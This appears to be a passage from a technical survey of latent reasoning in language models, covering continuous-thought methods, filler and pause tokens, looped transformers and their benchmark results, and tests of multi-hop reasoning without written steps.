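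Using a fixed number of vectors allows much stronger compression, but gives a ten-step problem the same amount of hidden computation as a two-step one. With direct supervision, the number of vectors adjusts to the problem, but it can't fall much below the length of the text divided by *c*. For GSM8K solutions written in sentences, C-MTP with groups of two needed about 34 vectors, while CODI used six. The calculation doesn't need much of the wording in these solutions, but a directly supervised model still has to reproduce it.

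Direct supervision also trains the model under easier conditions than it later faces. During training, every vector follows correct ones calculated from the worked solution, but in use it follows the model's own predictions, and one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong. Coconut and CODI, by contrast, always train on vectors the model produced itself. A later section covers how these differences affect accuracy on longer problems.

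All five methods need worked solutions and extra training. Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs neither. As *SIM-CoT* describes it, the model calculates the probability *p*ᵥ of every token *v* but feeds back a weighted average of their embeddings instead of picking one:

*h*_soft = Σᵥ *p*ᵥ · *e*(*v*)

In Soft Thinking, if the model gives 24 a probability of 0.7 and 28 a probability of 0.3, the next input is 70% the embedding of 24 and 30% that of 28. A model can probably use such a mixture without extra training because the mixture stays close to inputs it was trained on. Coconut's vectors can lie anywhere, so the model needs training to use them. Adding Soft Thinking to Coconut or SIM-CoT changed accuracy on GSM8K by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is too little to count as an effect.

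Models can also switch between vectors and words. Hao and colleagues made a trained Coconut model end its hidden phase early on ProsQA and write out the remaining steps. On one problem, it reached the wrong category after one continuous thought and the right one after two. Yerram and colleagues think such hybrids may be necessary for realistic problems. On solutions written in sentences, C-MTP's errors were mostly in the arithmetic. Larger groups did much less harm on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A hybrid could therefore use vectors for the loosely worded parts of a solution and write out the calculations, where a single wrong token matters most.

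## Adding hidden computation with filler tokens and looped layers

Coconut and CODI learn from worked solutions how to use their extra passes. Developers can also let a model do more hidden computation without showing it which steps to carry out. They can put meaningless tokens between the question and the answer, which adds positions, or run the same layers several times for each token, which adds depth.

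### Pause tokens

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn to use pause tokens, which also appeared in the Coconut tests. If a question is 50 tokens long, a standard model computes 50 vectors in each layer before it starts to answer. With ten pause tokens after the question, it computes 60. The researchers ignore the model's predictions at the pause tokens.

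"Think Before You Speak" pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pause tokens inserted at a random 10% of positions. It then fine-tuned them on nine tasks with either 10 or 50 pauses after each question, and reported the better of the two results. The larger model did better than a model with standard training on eight of the nine tasks. Its biggest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. On GSM8K, which requires calculating in several steps, it improved only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

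Most of the benefit of pause tokens depended on including them in pretraining. When Goyal and colleagues added them only during fine-tuning, gains were smaller and limited to about five tasks, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-2 gained nothing from pause tokens without a curriculum. Adding a row of full stops to a standard model didn't help either.

### What a row of dots can compute

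Pause tokens make the computation wider but not deeper. Unlike a written token, a pause can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so adding pauses doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. In the earlier example of the numbered boxes, a three-layer model that follows one link per layer still couldn't get past the third link, however many pauses it had.

Filler tokens can help when a problem breaks up into many independent checks. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built such a task, called 3SUM, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The model reads a list of digit strings and decides whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in each digit position. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

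Twelve items form 66 pairs. If the model has a dot for each pair, one layer can compute the sums of all the pairs at once, and the next can check whether any third item cancels each sum. The position that gives the answer then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. Longer lists need more dots but no more layers.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters from scratch. On inputs of 12 three-digit items, it got 100% right with filler dots. Without them it got 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. With six items, the network could learn the task with or without dots. On a second task, which involves matching pairs in a disguised list, the best runs got 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps, so filler gave about 91% of the improvement that written steps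 did.

But the network also needed examples with the pair sums written out to learn to use the dots. These made up half of its training set, and examples with dots made up the other half. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, with 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. They also tried worked solutions that moved on to a triple's next digit only if the previous digit had summed to zero. With these, eight of nine runs did not benefit from the dots, and the ninth barely used them.

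The network therefore had to be trained on worked steps that were independent of one another. The steps in ordinary written reasoning rarely are, so Pfau and colleagues doubted that the language models of 2024 would benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) has since found gains in larger open-weight models, which a later section discusses.

### Running a block of layers again

Looped models add the depth that dots can't. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn, on about 800 billion tokens. It has two input layers *P*, a block *R* of four layers that repeats, and two output layers *C*. For a text *x* and *r* loops:

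*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1, …, *r*

*p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

Here *s*₀ is random noise and *p* contains the probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though the model stores weights for only eight. The processed text *e* enters every loop, so the block can keep correcting its state against the input. Starting from noise encourages the block to reach the same result from any starting state.

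During training, the number of loops varies at random:

*τ* ~ Normal(log 32 − *σ*²/2, *σ*), with *σ* = ½

*r* = 1 + Poisson(*e*^*τ*)

(The *e* in the second line is the mathematical constant.) This gives an average of 33 loops. Most draws are below the average and a few are far above it, so the model trains on both short and long runs. To save memory, training traces errors back through only the last eight loops.

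Making a network deeper doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use the depth. Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train their looped model. In the first run, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical, so the model predicted the same thing everywhere. In the second, the looped block learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so predictions were as good with one loop as with 32.

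In the successful run, the benefit of looping varied by task. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 23.0% with four loops to 34.4% with 16 and 38.2% with 32. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, it levelled off at about 93.5% after 16 loops. On GSM8K, Huginn got 42.1% under lenient marking with 32 loops and 0% with one. Huginn wrote out its steps on that test, so the score doesn't measure hidden reasoning alone. One loop is also a weak baseline because the model had rarely trained that way, so stopping it there is a bit like removing most of the layers from an ordinary model.

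### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a pair of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. (A different group wrote the superposition proof.) The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and runs all 24 of its layers four times. The team began training with eight loops but cut the number to four because training became unstable.

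Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and a small added component, the exit gate, estimates whether to stop there. If *p*(*t*) is the probability of stopping after loop *t* and *L*(*t*) is the prediction error at that point, training minimizes

*L* = Σₜ *p*(*t*) · *L*(*t*) − *β* · *H*(*p*)

where *H* measures how evenly the stopping probabilities are spread. Without *H*, later loops tend to predict better, so they get more weight, receive more training and improve further, until the model always uses every loop. In use, the model stops once the total probability of having stopped passes a threshold. If the probabilities for the first three loops are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.27, a threshold of 0.5 ends the computation after two loops and a threshold of 0.8 after three.

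The smaller Ouro scored 78.9% on GSM8K and 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters, scored 72.9% and 59.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-4B did better, with 73.2% to Ouro's 67.4%. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of looping, because the two models trained on different data, and Ouro's later training stages included a lot of mathematics and solved problems. With four loops, Ouro also uses roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model four times its size.

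Running Ouro with more loops than it was trained with didn't help. Its MMLU score rose from 41.2% with one loop to 67.5% with four, then fell to 64.5% with eight. A version of the larger Ouro model that also writes out its reasoning fell much further on olympiad problems, from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight.

### Same size or same computation

A looped model can be compared with an ordinary model that has the same number of parameters, or with a larger one that does the same amount of computation. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) does both, comparing ordinary models of four and 12 blocks of layers with a looped model that stores four blocks but applies blocks 12 times in total. Only the comparison with the 12-block model can show whether repeating layers is better than having more of them.

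Zhu and colleagues ran both comparisons on small networks with an arithmetic task. The network has to work out an expression such as 5 × 6 + 4 and give the remainder after division by 23, here 11, without writing any steps. Accuracy depended on the maximum number of operations:

| Network | Layers applied | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
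| 3 layers, run four times | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, run once | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

On the longest problems, three layers run four times did far better than 12 separate layers, with the same amount of computation and a quarter of the layers to store. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the task consists of one procedure applied repeatedly, which a looped network has to learn only once. All the networks had the same amount of training, so the 12-layer one might have caught up with more. In another experiment, which tested memory for invented biographies, networks stored about two bits per parameter with or without looping.

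Looping also helped with reasoning in other tests. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a 12-layer model by Frey and colleagues that could repeat each layer up to three times. It scored 6.4% higher on mathematics than a 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation, but looping barely helped with everyday knowledge. Saunshi and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth, whether the depth comes from loops or from new layers. On simple reasoning tasks, the rise was 1.19 times as steep with loops as with new layers.

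The evidence for looping is less clear in larger models. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model of 1.4 billion parameters with ordinary models trained on the same data. The looped model beat an ordinary model of the same size on all 12 tests, including by 14 points on GSM8K. It came close to a 3.9-billion-parameter ordinary model that uses the same computation when run on reasoning and reading comprehension, but it didn't win overall and took 1.4 times the resources to train. Most of the 14-point gain therefore probably comes from extra computation, which a larger ordinary model could also provide. However, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loop the Loopies!* that their looped models, trained with a recipe designed around loops, consistently beat ordinary ones for the same pretraining computation.

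### Larger looped models in 2026

According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, the Chinese company Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary models for the same computation. For GLM-5.4, it instead adapted GLM-5, an existing model with about 750 billion parameters, so that a block of 28 layers runs twice. In a trial with a 30-billion-parameter version, the change clearly improved quality for about 10% more training cost, with the largest gains in mathematics, scientific reasoning and long texts. Z.ai considers GLM-5.4 comparable to models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but nobody has confirmed this independently.

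Converting a finished model into a looped one seems to need training. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, an unreviewed test by a small firm, repeated some middle layers of two finished Qwen models without retraining them. None of the dozens of settings raised accuracy beyond noise. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) continues training existing models with a random number of loops, much as Geiping and colleagues did when training from scratch.

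Thinking Machines released the open-weight Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), it has 26.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the middle 12 layers run three times, so each token passes through 48 layers in total. The company also trained a research version with a variable number of loops. It reports that going from one loop to three raised this version's time horizon without written steps, a measure based on how long tasks take people, from 16 to 37 seconds. It also reports that accuracy on a test of sequential logic kept improving up to ten loops, although the model had trained with at most five.

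Each loop also increases running time and memory use, because it adds a full pass through the repeated block and, in standard designs, its own cache of earlier results (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). *AdaPonderLM* (2026) builds on PonderLM, which repeats its computation a fixed number of times per token. AdaPonderLM skips repetitions that add little, which reduced computation by about 10% with similar accuracy.

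### Control over the steps

Stepwise Internalization and Coconut need worked solutions for each kind of problem. Looped models learn from ordinary text, so they can use the extra depth on any task, and a developer can change the number of loops later, within limits. But nobody specifies what each loop should do. SIM-CoT can train its second vector to represent 4+24=28, while Ouro's second loop is trained only to help predict the next token, so researchers who look inside a looped model don't have a list of intermediate results to check for.

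Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's loops are more faithful than written reasoning because later loops change the answer. They asked Ouro whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs mean the same thing, and its answers after the second and fourth loops agreed on only 361 pairs. Coin flips would agree on about 500, so the model may have leaned towards "yes" at one loop and "no" at the other. The result shows that later loops affect the answer, but it doesn't show what they compute.

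Ouro can also use the shared cache that MBaert warned about. To save memory while generating text, it can keep only the cached results of its fourth and last loop, with almost no loss on GSM8K (78.85%, compared with 78.92%). The first loop for each new token then reads what the fourth loop computed for earlier tokens.

Looped models can still write out their reasoning. Thinking Machines found that these traces became shorter as it added loops, but judged them still readable. Training determines which steps a looped model leaves out of the text, whereas in Stepwise Internalization the developer chooses which steps to remove.

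## How much accuracy survives on longer and less tidy problems

To compare continuous-thought methods under shared conditions, Yerram and colleagues ran several of them on the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, with three kinds of worked solution:

- bare equations, averaging about 25 tokens
- one sentence per step, averaging about 62 tokens
- full solutions that the model had written itself, averaging about 350 tokens

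Hidden reasoning came fairly close to written reasoning on the equations and sentences, but did far worse on the full solutions.

### Short equations

Yerram and colleagues report no direct-answering score for this model, so calculating the share of the gap recovered requires a baseline from another paper. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained the same Llama model to answer directly, and it scored 25.5% on GSM8K. Both papers' explicit-CoT models scored 61.9%, so combining their results seems reasonable.

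| Method | GSM8K accuracy | As a percentage of explicit CoT | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 25.5% | 41% | 0% |
| CoLaR, groups of two tokens | 41.2% | 67% | 43% |
| Coconut | 45.3% | 73% | 54% |
| CODI | 53.0% | 86% | 76% |
| C-MTP, groups of two tokens | 53.3% | 86% | 76% |
| SIM-CoT | 54.0% | 87% | 78% |
| Explicit CoT | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |

CODI, C-MTP and SIM-CoT are practically tied. Ferreira and colleagues used the developers' releases of CODI and SIM-CoT, which scored 55.5% and 56.1% and recovered 82% and 84% of the gap. If two copies of the same method can differ by two points, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better than another. The Coconut figure is less comparable because Yerram and colleagues copied it from Shen and colleagues' paper.

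Papers often report accuracy as a percentage of explicit CoT's accuracy, as in the third column. This makes hidden reasoning look better than it is, since a model that answers directly already reaches 41%.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice among the best methods. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, explicit CoT got 68.2% and CODI 44.5%, so CODI kept 65% of explicit accuracy instead of 86%. SIM-CoT's training was so unstable on this model that Yerram and colleagues left it out of their results.

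### From sentences to full solutions

For the longest solutions, Yerram and colleagues switched from GSM8K to MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained each model on its own attempts at the training problems, using only those that reached the right answer. The CODI scores for MATH below are the best of three settings.

| Model and type of solution | Test | Explicit CoT | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
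| Llama, equations | GSM8K | 61.9% | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama, sentences | GSM8K | 53.7% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| Llama, full solutions | MATH | 23.8% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen, full solutions | MATH | 52.8% | 14.5% | 14.2% |

Writing the reasoning steps as sentences lowered CODI's accuracy, but it lowered explicit CoT's accuracy more, so CODI kept 89% of explicit CoT's accuracy. On MATH with Llama, CODI kept 42% and C-MTP kept 31%. Yerram and colleagues summarize this as roughly 35%, but with Qwen both kept only a little over a quarter.

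It's hard to tell how much of this drop comes from the length of the solutions, because the problems also became harder and the training set much smaller. MATH has 7,500 training problems, compared with about 385,000 in GSM8k-Aug. If Llama attempted each MATH training problem once and succeeded as often as it does on the test, it would have produced only about 1,800 usable solutions.

The explicit-CoT model depended little on those solutions because Llama already scored 24.0% on MATH before this training, but CODI had to learn a new way of computing from them. In a separate experiment with 50,000 equation problems, CODI reached only 20.9% on GSM8K, worse than direct answering. So a few thousand examples would probably have been too few for CODI even if the solutions had been short.

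A lack of examples may not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Qwen solves more than twice as many MATH problems as Llama, so it presumably had more solutions to learn from, yet it kept a smaller share of its accuracy. But Qwen also kept a smaller share on GSM8K, where both models had the same training problems.

Yerram and colleagues don't give a direct-answering score for MATH, so we can't rule out that the vectors contributed very little. A cleaner test would keep the GSM8K problems and replace their equations with full solutions, which would change the length of the reasoning without changing the difficulty of the problems.

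### Questions where written steps don't help

Ferreira and colleagues also trained models on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with explanations written by people. The explicit-CoT model learned to write the facts that support the right answer before choosing an answer. Accuracy was 68.3% for direct answering, 66.4% for CODI, 64.4% for SIM-CoT and 62.9% for explicit CoT.

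The share of the gap recovered has no useful meaning here. For CODI, the formula gives

(66.4 − 68.3) ÷ (62.9 − 68.3) = 0.35

and for SIM-CoT it gives 0.72. SIM-CoT gets the higher share because it is *less* accurate. The formula assumes that written steps help, and when they hurt, it measures how much of the harm a method reproduces.

Explicit CoT may do badly on ECQA because people wrote its explanations to justify answers they already knew. A model that doesn't know the answer can write plausible facts supporting a wrong option and then choose it.

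On CommonsenseQA, the source of ECQA's questions, Yerram and colleagues found that with Qwen, CODI scored 77.1% and explicit CoT scored 74.4%. This may not show a benefit from hidden reasoning, because they didn't include a model that answers directly, which might have done as well as CODI.

### Claims of matching or beating written reasoning

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, report that their method beats explicit CoT on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The model draws a variable number of vectors at random before it answers, and training favours short sequences that lead to the right answer. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 37.1% with this method and 15.7% with explicit CoT. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 53.1% and 19.2%.

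These explicit-CoT scores are too low for a fair comparison. Zou, Huang and colleagues trained the latent models for the task but only prompted the explicit ones to write steps. The same 1-billion-parameter model reaches 61.9% after training on written steps. Hao and colleagues got 42.2% from a closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama that answered directly, more than twice what Zou, Huang and colleagues report with written steps.

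The length of the written solutions is also suspicious. They averaged 120 to 122 tokens for every model and test, even though the tests differ a lot in difficulty. A length limit may have cut off many solutions before they reached an answer.

The latent baselines have similar problems. Zou, Huang and colleagues report 13.3% accuracy for CODI with the smallest Llama, but Yerram and colleagues got 53.0% with the official code. The CODI baseline in the CoLaR paper didn't match Yerram and colleagues' results either, and they suspect that CoLaR's developers didn't have access to the official code. Latent Thought Flow recovers about 32% of the gap when measured against the trained baselines in the table above, less than half as much as CODI.

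*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier latent methods fall further behind explicit CoT as models grow beyond a billion parameters. The paper's method, LOTUS, came within one point of explicit CoT on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and beat it on average on other arithmetic tests. LOTUS also matched explicit CoT when the worked solutions contained ordinary language, and completed the reasoning phase 6.9 times as fast.

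LOTUS places a grid of blank positions between the question and the answer, with one block for each step. It runs the whole model over the grid several times, and training pushes each position towards the matching token in the worked solution. The model therefore works on all the steps in parallel and doesn't have to compress them into a few vectors.

Developers must fix the size of the grid in advance, and Fan and colleagues chose one that fits nearly all the solutions in their data. This is practical for GSM8K, whose problems take at most eight steps. Solutions to competition problems are longer and vary more in layout, so the method may not work as well on them.

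*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) reports the newest of these results. Its method, FLaRe, reaches 97% of explicit CoT's accuracy on arithmetic in a quarter of the time. One network learns to compress a solution's equations into a few vectors, eight by default. The main model then learns to produce such vectors from the question by refining random noise in 20 steps. Training ends with extra questions that have answers but no worked solutions, so some of FLaRe's accuracy may come from the additional data.

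Parity therefore looks achievable for small models on school arithmetic with short solutions. Tests of larger models are rare, and the main example above 8 billion parameters is a hybrid method, *LaTER*, in which Qwen3-14B reasons in vectors for a while and then writes out the rest of its solution. *LaTER* (2026) reports that accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 70.0% to 73.3% without extra training and to 80.0% with it.

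Those gains amount to one and three more problems solved, respectively. Without extra training, the average length fell from 15,730 tokens to 10,661, so the model still did much of its reasoning in text. The result suggests that a hidden phase can shorten written reasoning, but not that hidden reasoning can replace it.

### Too few steps, weak feedback or unfamiliar problems

A model that reasons in vectors may lose accuracy because it has too few sequential steps, gets too little guidance during training, or has learned something that only works on familiar problems.

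CODI's low accuracy on MATH did not consistently improve with more vectors. With Llama, it was 8.5% with six vectors, 9.9% with ten and 7.9% with 20, and Qwen's scores followed the same pattern. C-MTP used about 164 vectors per problem with Llama and still did worse than CODI with six. Twenty vectors may well be too few for a competition problem, but the lack of improvement suggests that CODI also has trouble learning to use the ones it has.

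Other results also point to a training problem. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that the instability extra vectors can cause in Coconut also affects CODI. Ouali and colleagues saw a related problem when they increased the number of vectors in an early version of FLaRe from eight to 32. The larger set stored worked solutions more precisely, and the share reproduced exactly rose from 96.8% to 99.4%. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4%, because the model had to generate the extra detail from the question alone.

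More direct guidance helps, at least on short problems. LOTUS gives every position in its grid a target token, and Fan and colleagues found that LOTUS needed both these targets and the repeated passes.

C-MTP failed on MATH even though it also gets feedback on every token. Its main weakness is that errors build up. In one GSM8K problem, Janet has 16 eggs, uses three for breakfast and four for muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. C-MTP correctly calculated 16 − 3 = 13, but then multiplied by 4 to get 52, subtracted 16 to get 36, and answered $72.

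Longer solutions give such errors more chances to occur. If C-MTP got each group of tokens right 99% of the time, it would complete 12 groups, about its average for GSM8K equations, without a mistake 89% of the time. For 164 groups, its average on MATH, that would fall to 19%. Not every mistake makes the final answer wrong, however. A model that writes ordinary text can also build on its own errors, but it doesn't have to pick several tokens at once.

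Sometimes the vectors contain a correct solution that the model fails to use. Ouali and colleagues had a separate decoder write out FLaRe's vectors as text and took the answer from that text. In one version, this scored 61.3% on GSM8K, compared with 50.7% for the model's own answers from the same vectors. Some of the difference may come from the decoder rather than the vectors, because it writes one token at a time and can repair small errors as it goes.

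Hidden reasoning may also make a model's answers less consistent. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) compares repeated attempts at the same problems. Models more often got at least one of 100 attempts right with hidden steps than with written steps, but their most common answer was right less often, by around 3 to 4% when more of the steps were hidden.

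The evidence on unfamiliar problems is mixed. With Llama, CODI kept 93% of explicit CoT's accuracy on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, and 87% on GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems. It kept 86% on GSM8K itself. With Qwen, it kept 92% on SVAMP but only 40% on GSM-Hard. Larger numbers make each calculation harder, so that drop may be due more to arithmetic than to unfamiliarity.

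Yerram and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing GSM8k-Aug problems into two halves that shared no pattern of operations. They trained on one half and tested on both, then swapped the halves. The averages are:

| Steps per problem | CODI, familiar patterns | CODI, new patterns | C-MTP, familiar patterns | C-MTP, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.8% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 57.0% |
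| 3 | 41.1% | 26.8% | 55.9% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 15.5% | 33.0% | 24.4% |

Yerram and colleagues conclude that C-MTP handles new patterns better. Its lead is clear on problems with three and four steps, but the methods are about even on two-step problems. C-MTP also does better on familiar patterns in the longer problems, so its lead there isn't only due to better transfer.

For both methods, the number of steps affected accuracy more than whether the pattern was new. CODI's accuracy on familiar patterns fell by almost 58 points between two-step and four-step problems, even though it had twice as many vectors for the longer ones. New patterns never lowered its accuracy by more than about 18 points on average. However, Yerram and colleagues didn't train an explicit-CoT model on the same halves, and such a model might also have lost accuracy on new patterns.

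## What general-purpose models can solve without writing steps

The models described so far had special training or extra computation to help them reason without words. Ordinary large models can also skip their written steps when a user tells them to answer at once, and they sometimes get multi-step problems right this way. Yijiong Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this with short chains of arithmetic such as

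E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1

The model has to give the value of A, which is 9. This is a five-step problem because Yu counts the first line as a step. All the values lie between 0 and 19, so guessing is right about 5% of the time. Yu also tried writing the equations in reverse order, starting with A = B − 1, and dividing all the numbers by ten. Yu tested Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, and a Mistral 7B that had internalized its steps on GSM8K through Deng, Choi and Shieber's method of gradually deleting them.

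| Model and format | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, original order | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reversed order | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, divided by ten | 90.1% | 80.5% | 59.1% |
| Mistral 7B, original order | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B, reversed order | 13.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B, divided by ten | 10.0% | 15.2% | 5.4% |

When Qwen models wrote out their steps, even one with 1.5 billion parameters got almost every problem right in every format. Qwen is about ten times the size of Mistral, and Mistral was trained on a different kind of problem, so the table doesn't show that prompting works better than training.

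The effect of reversing the equations is more informative, because it suggests that Qwen used a method sensitive to the order of the lines. A transformer processes text from left to right, so in the original order it can work out D as soon as it reaches the second line. In the reversed order, it reaches A = B − 1 before it has a value for B and has to leave most of the work until the end. A model could skip the intermediate values by computing 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 directly, but then the order of the lines should hardly matter.

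### Two facts, one answer

Other tests use facts that a model learned in training. A two-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where a certain person was born. The model has to find the country and then its capital. Researchers call the country the bridge entity because it connects the two facts. Its name doesn't appear in the question.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model found the bridge. The training text may have mentioned the person and the capital on the same page, so the model could have learned to link them directly. The person's name may also suggest a country, which makes the capital easy to guess.

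In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop inside the model instead of counting correct answers. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer, or bridge, is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to Stevie Wonder. They then replaced the song with one by someone else, such as "Thriller". The original song gave a stronger signal in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, where chance is 50%.

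To test the second hop, they shifted the hidden state slightly so that it pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder. If the model uses the bridge to find his mother, this shift should bring its prediction closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". That happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, so only the first hop improved with size.

For the smallest model, both tests succeeded in up to 46% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues call this moderate evidence of two-hop reasoning. But if the tests were unrelated, their separate success rates of 71% and 64% would still lead both to succeed about 45% of the time, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. Results also varied a lot by question type. When the prompt named a president and asked for the anthem of the country that president leads, both tests succeeded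 in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the replacement.

### Facts learned separately and together

A 2025 follow-up by Yang and others attributes much, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions to memorized answers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), who cite this result in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorization by inventing the facts. For example, they taught models in one training document that Russ is married to Hay and in another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

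They created 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The other 243 were used for testing. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o could all answer many of the test questions when they first wrote out a fact such as "Russ is married to Hay", but none did better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

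The order in which the layers hold the facts doesn't seem to explain this. If layer 20 holds the fact about Russ and layer 10 the one about Hay, the model finds Hay too late to use the second fact. But a random arrangement would put about half the pairs in the right order, so accuracy should still be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training early layers of Llama on the first facts and later layers on the second, but this didn't help. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge didn't help either.

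Llama did get some answers right when both facts were in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning, because Llama could learn a direct link from Russ to Showing by reading about Russ, Hay and Showing together. It also answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts and ten unrelated pairs.

The best evidence comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions correctly. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered roughly 64% correctly, so it combined them in a little under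 a third of the possible cases.

Balesni and colleagues write that shortcuts can't explain this result, but models may have guessed some answers from the names. Their example of a country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A favourite programming language is much harder to guess from a name.

They suspect that learning the facts separately teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but not to use the same internal state to look up another fact. This doesn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. Pretraining may have prepared the model to use Scala in both ways, since the pretraining data contains many texts about Scala and none about Hay's birthplace. They leave this question open.

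Longer chains of reasoning are harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. As the number of hops increased, the training data the models needed grew exponentially and the number of layers they needed grew proportionally. Training on easier questions first reduced the data requirement but didn't remove it.

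### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Counting steps works for similar problems, but it is hard to compare a problem that involves four equations with one that requires two facts about Stevie Wonder. Researchers can instead measure difficulty by how long people take to solve each problem. They then test the model on the same problems without written steps. Its no-CoT time horizon is the human solving time at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 80% of 10-second problems, 50% of 30-second problems and 20% of 90-second problems has a horizon of 30 seconds. The 16 and 37 seconds that Thinking Machines reported for its looped model are on this kind of scale.

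Problems that take people the same amount of time can require either a long chain of reasoning or work that a model can do in parallel. A person might take a minute to add a long column of numbers and a minute to follow ten small deductions, but the same model could have very different time horizons on the two kinds of problem.

### Filler text and repeated questions

A direct answer doesn't always show the most a model can do without written steps, because meaningless filler text before the answer may help. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two older commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, performed the same with and without filler.

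More recent models do benefit from filler text on some tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* tested models on questions that require recalling two numbers and adding them, such as the number of US states plus the atomic number of gold. Adding 50 dots before the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%. Counting to 50 raised accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% for Kimi K2, another large open-weight model. Neither model had been trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning.

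Filler placed before the question didn't help. This would be expected if some of the useful computation happens at the filler positions, because positions in a transformer can't attend to later text and so can't compute anything about a question that comes after them.

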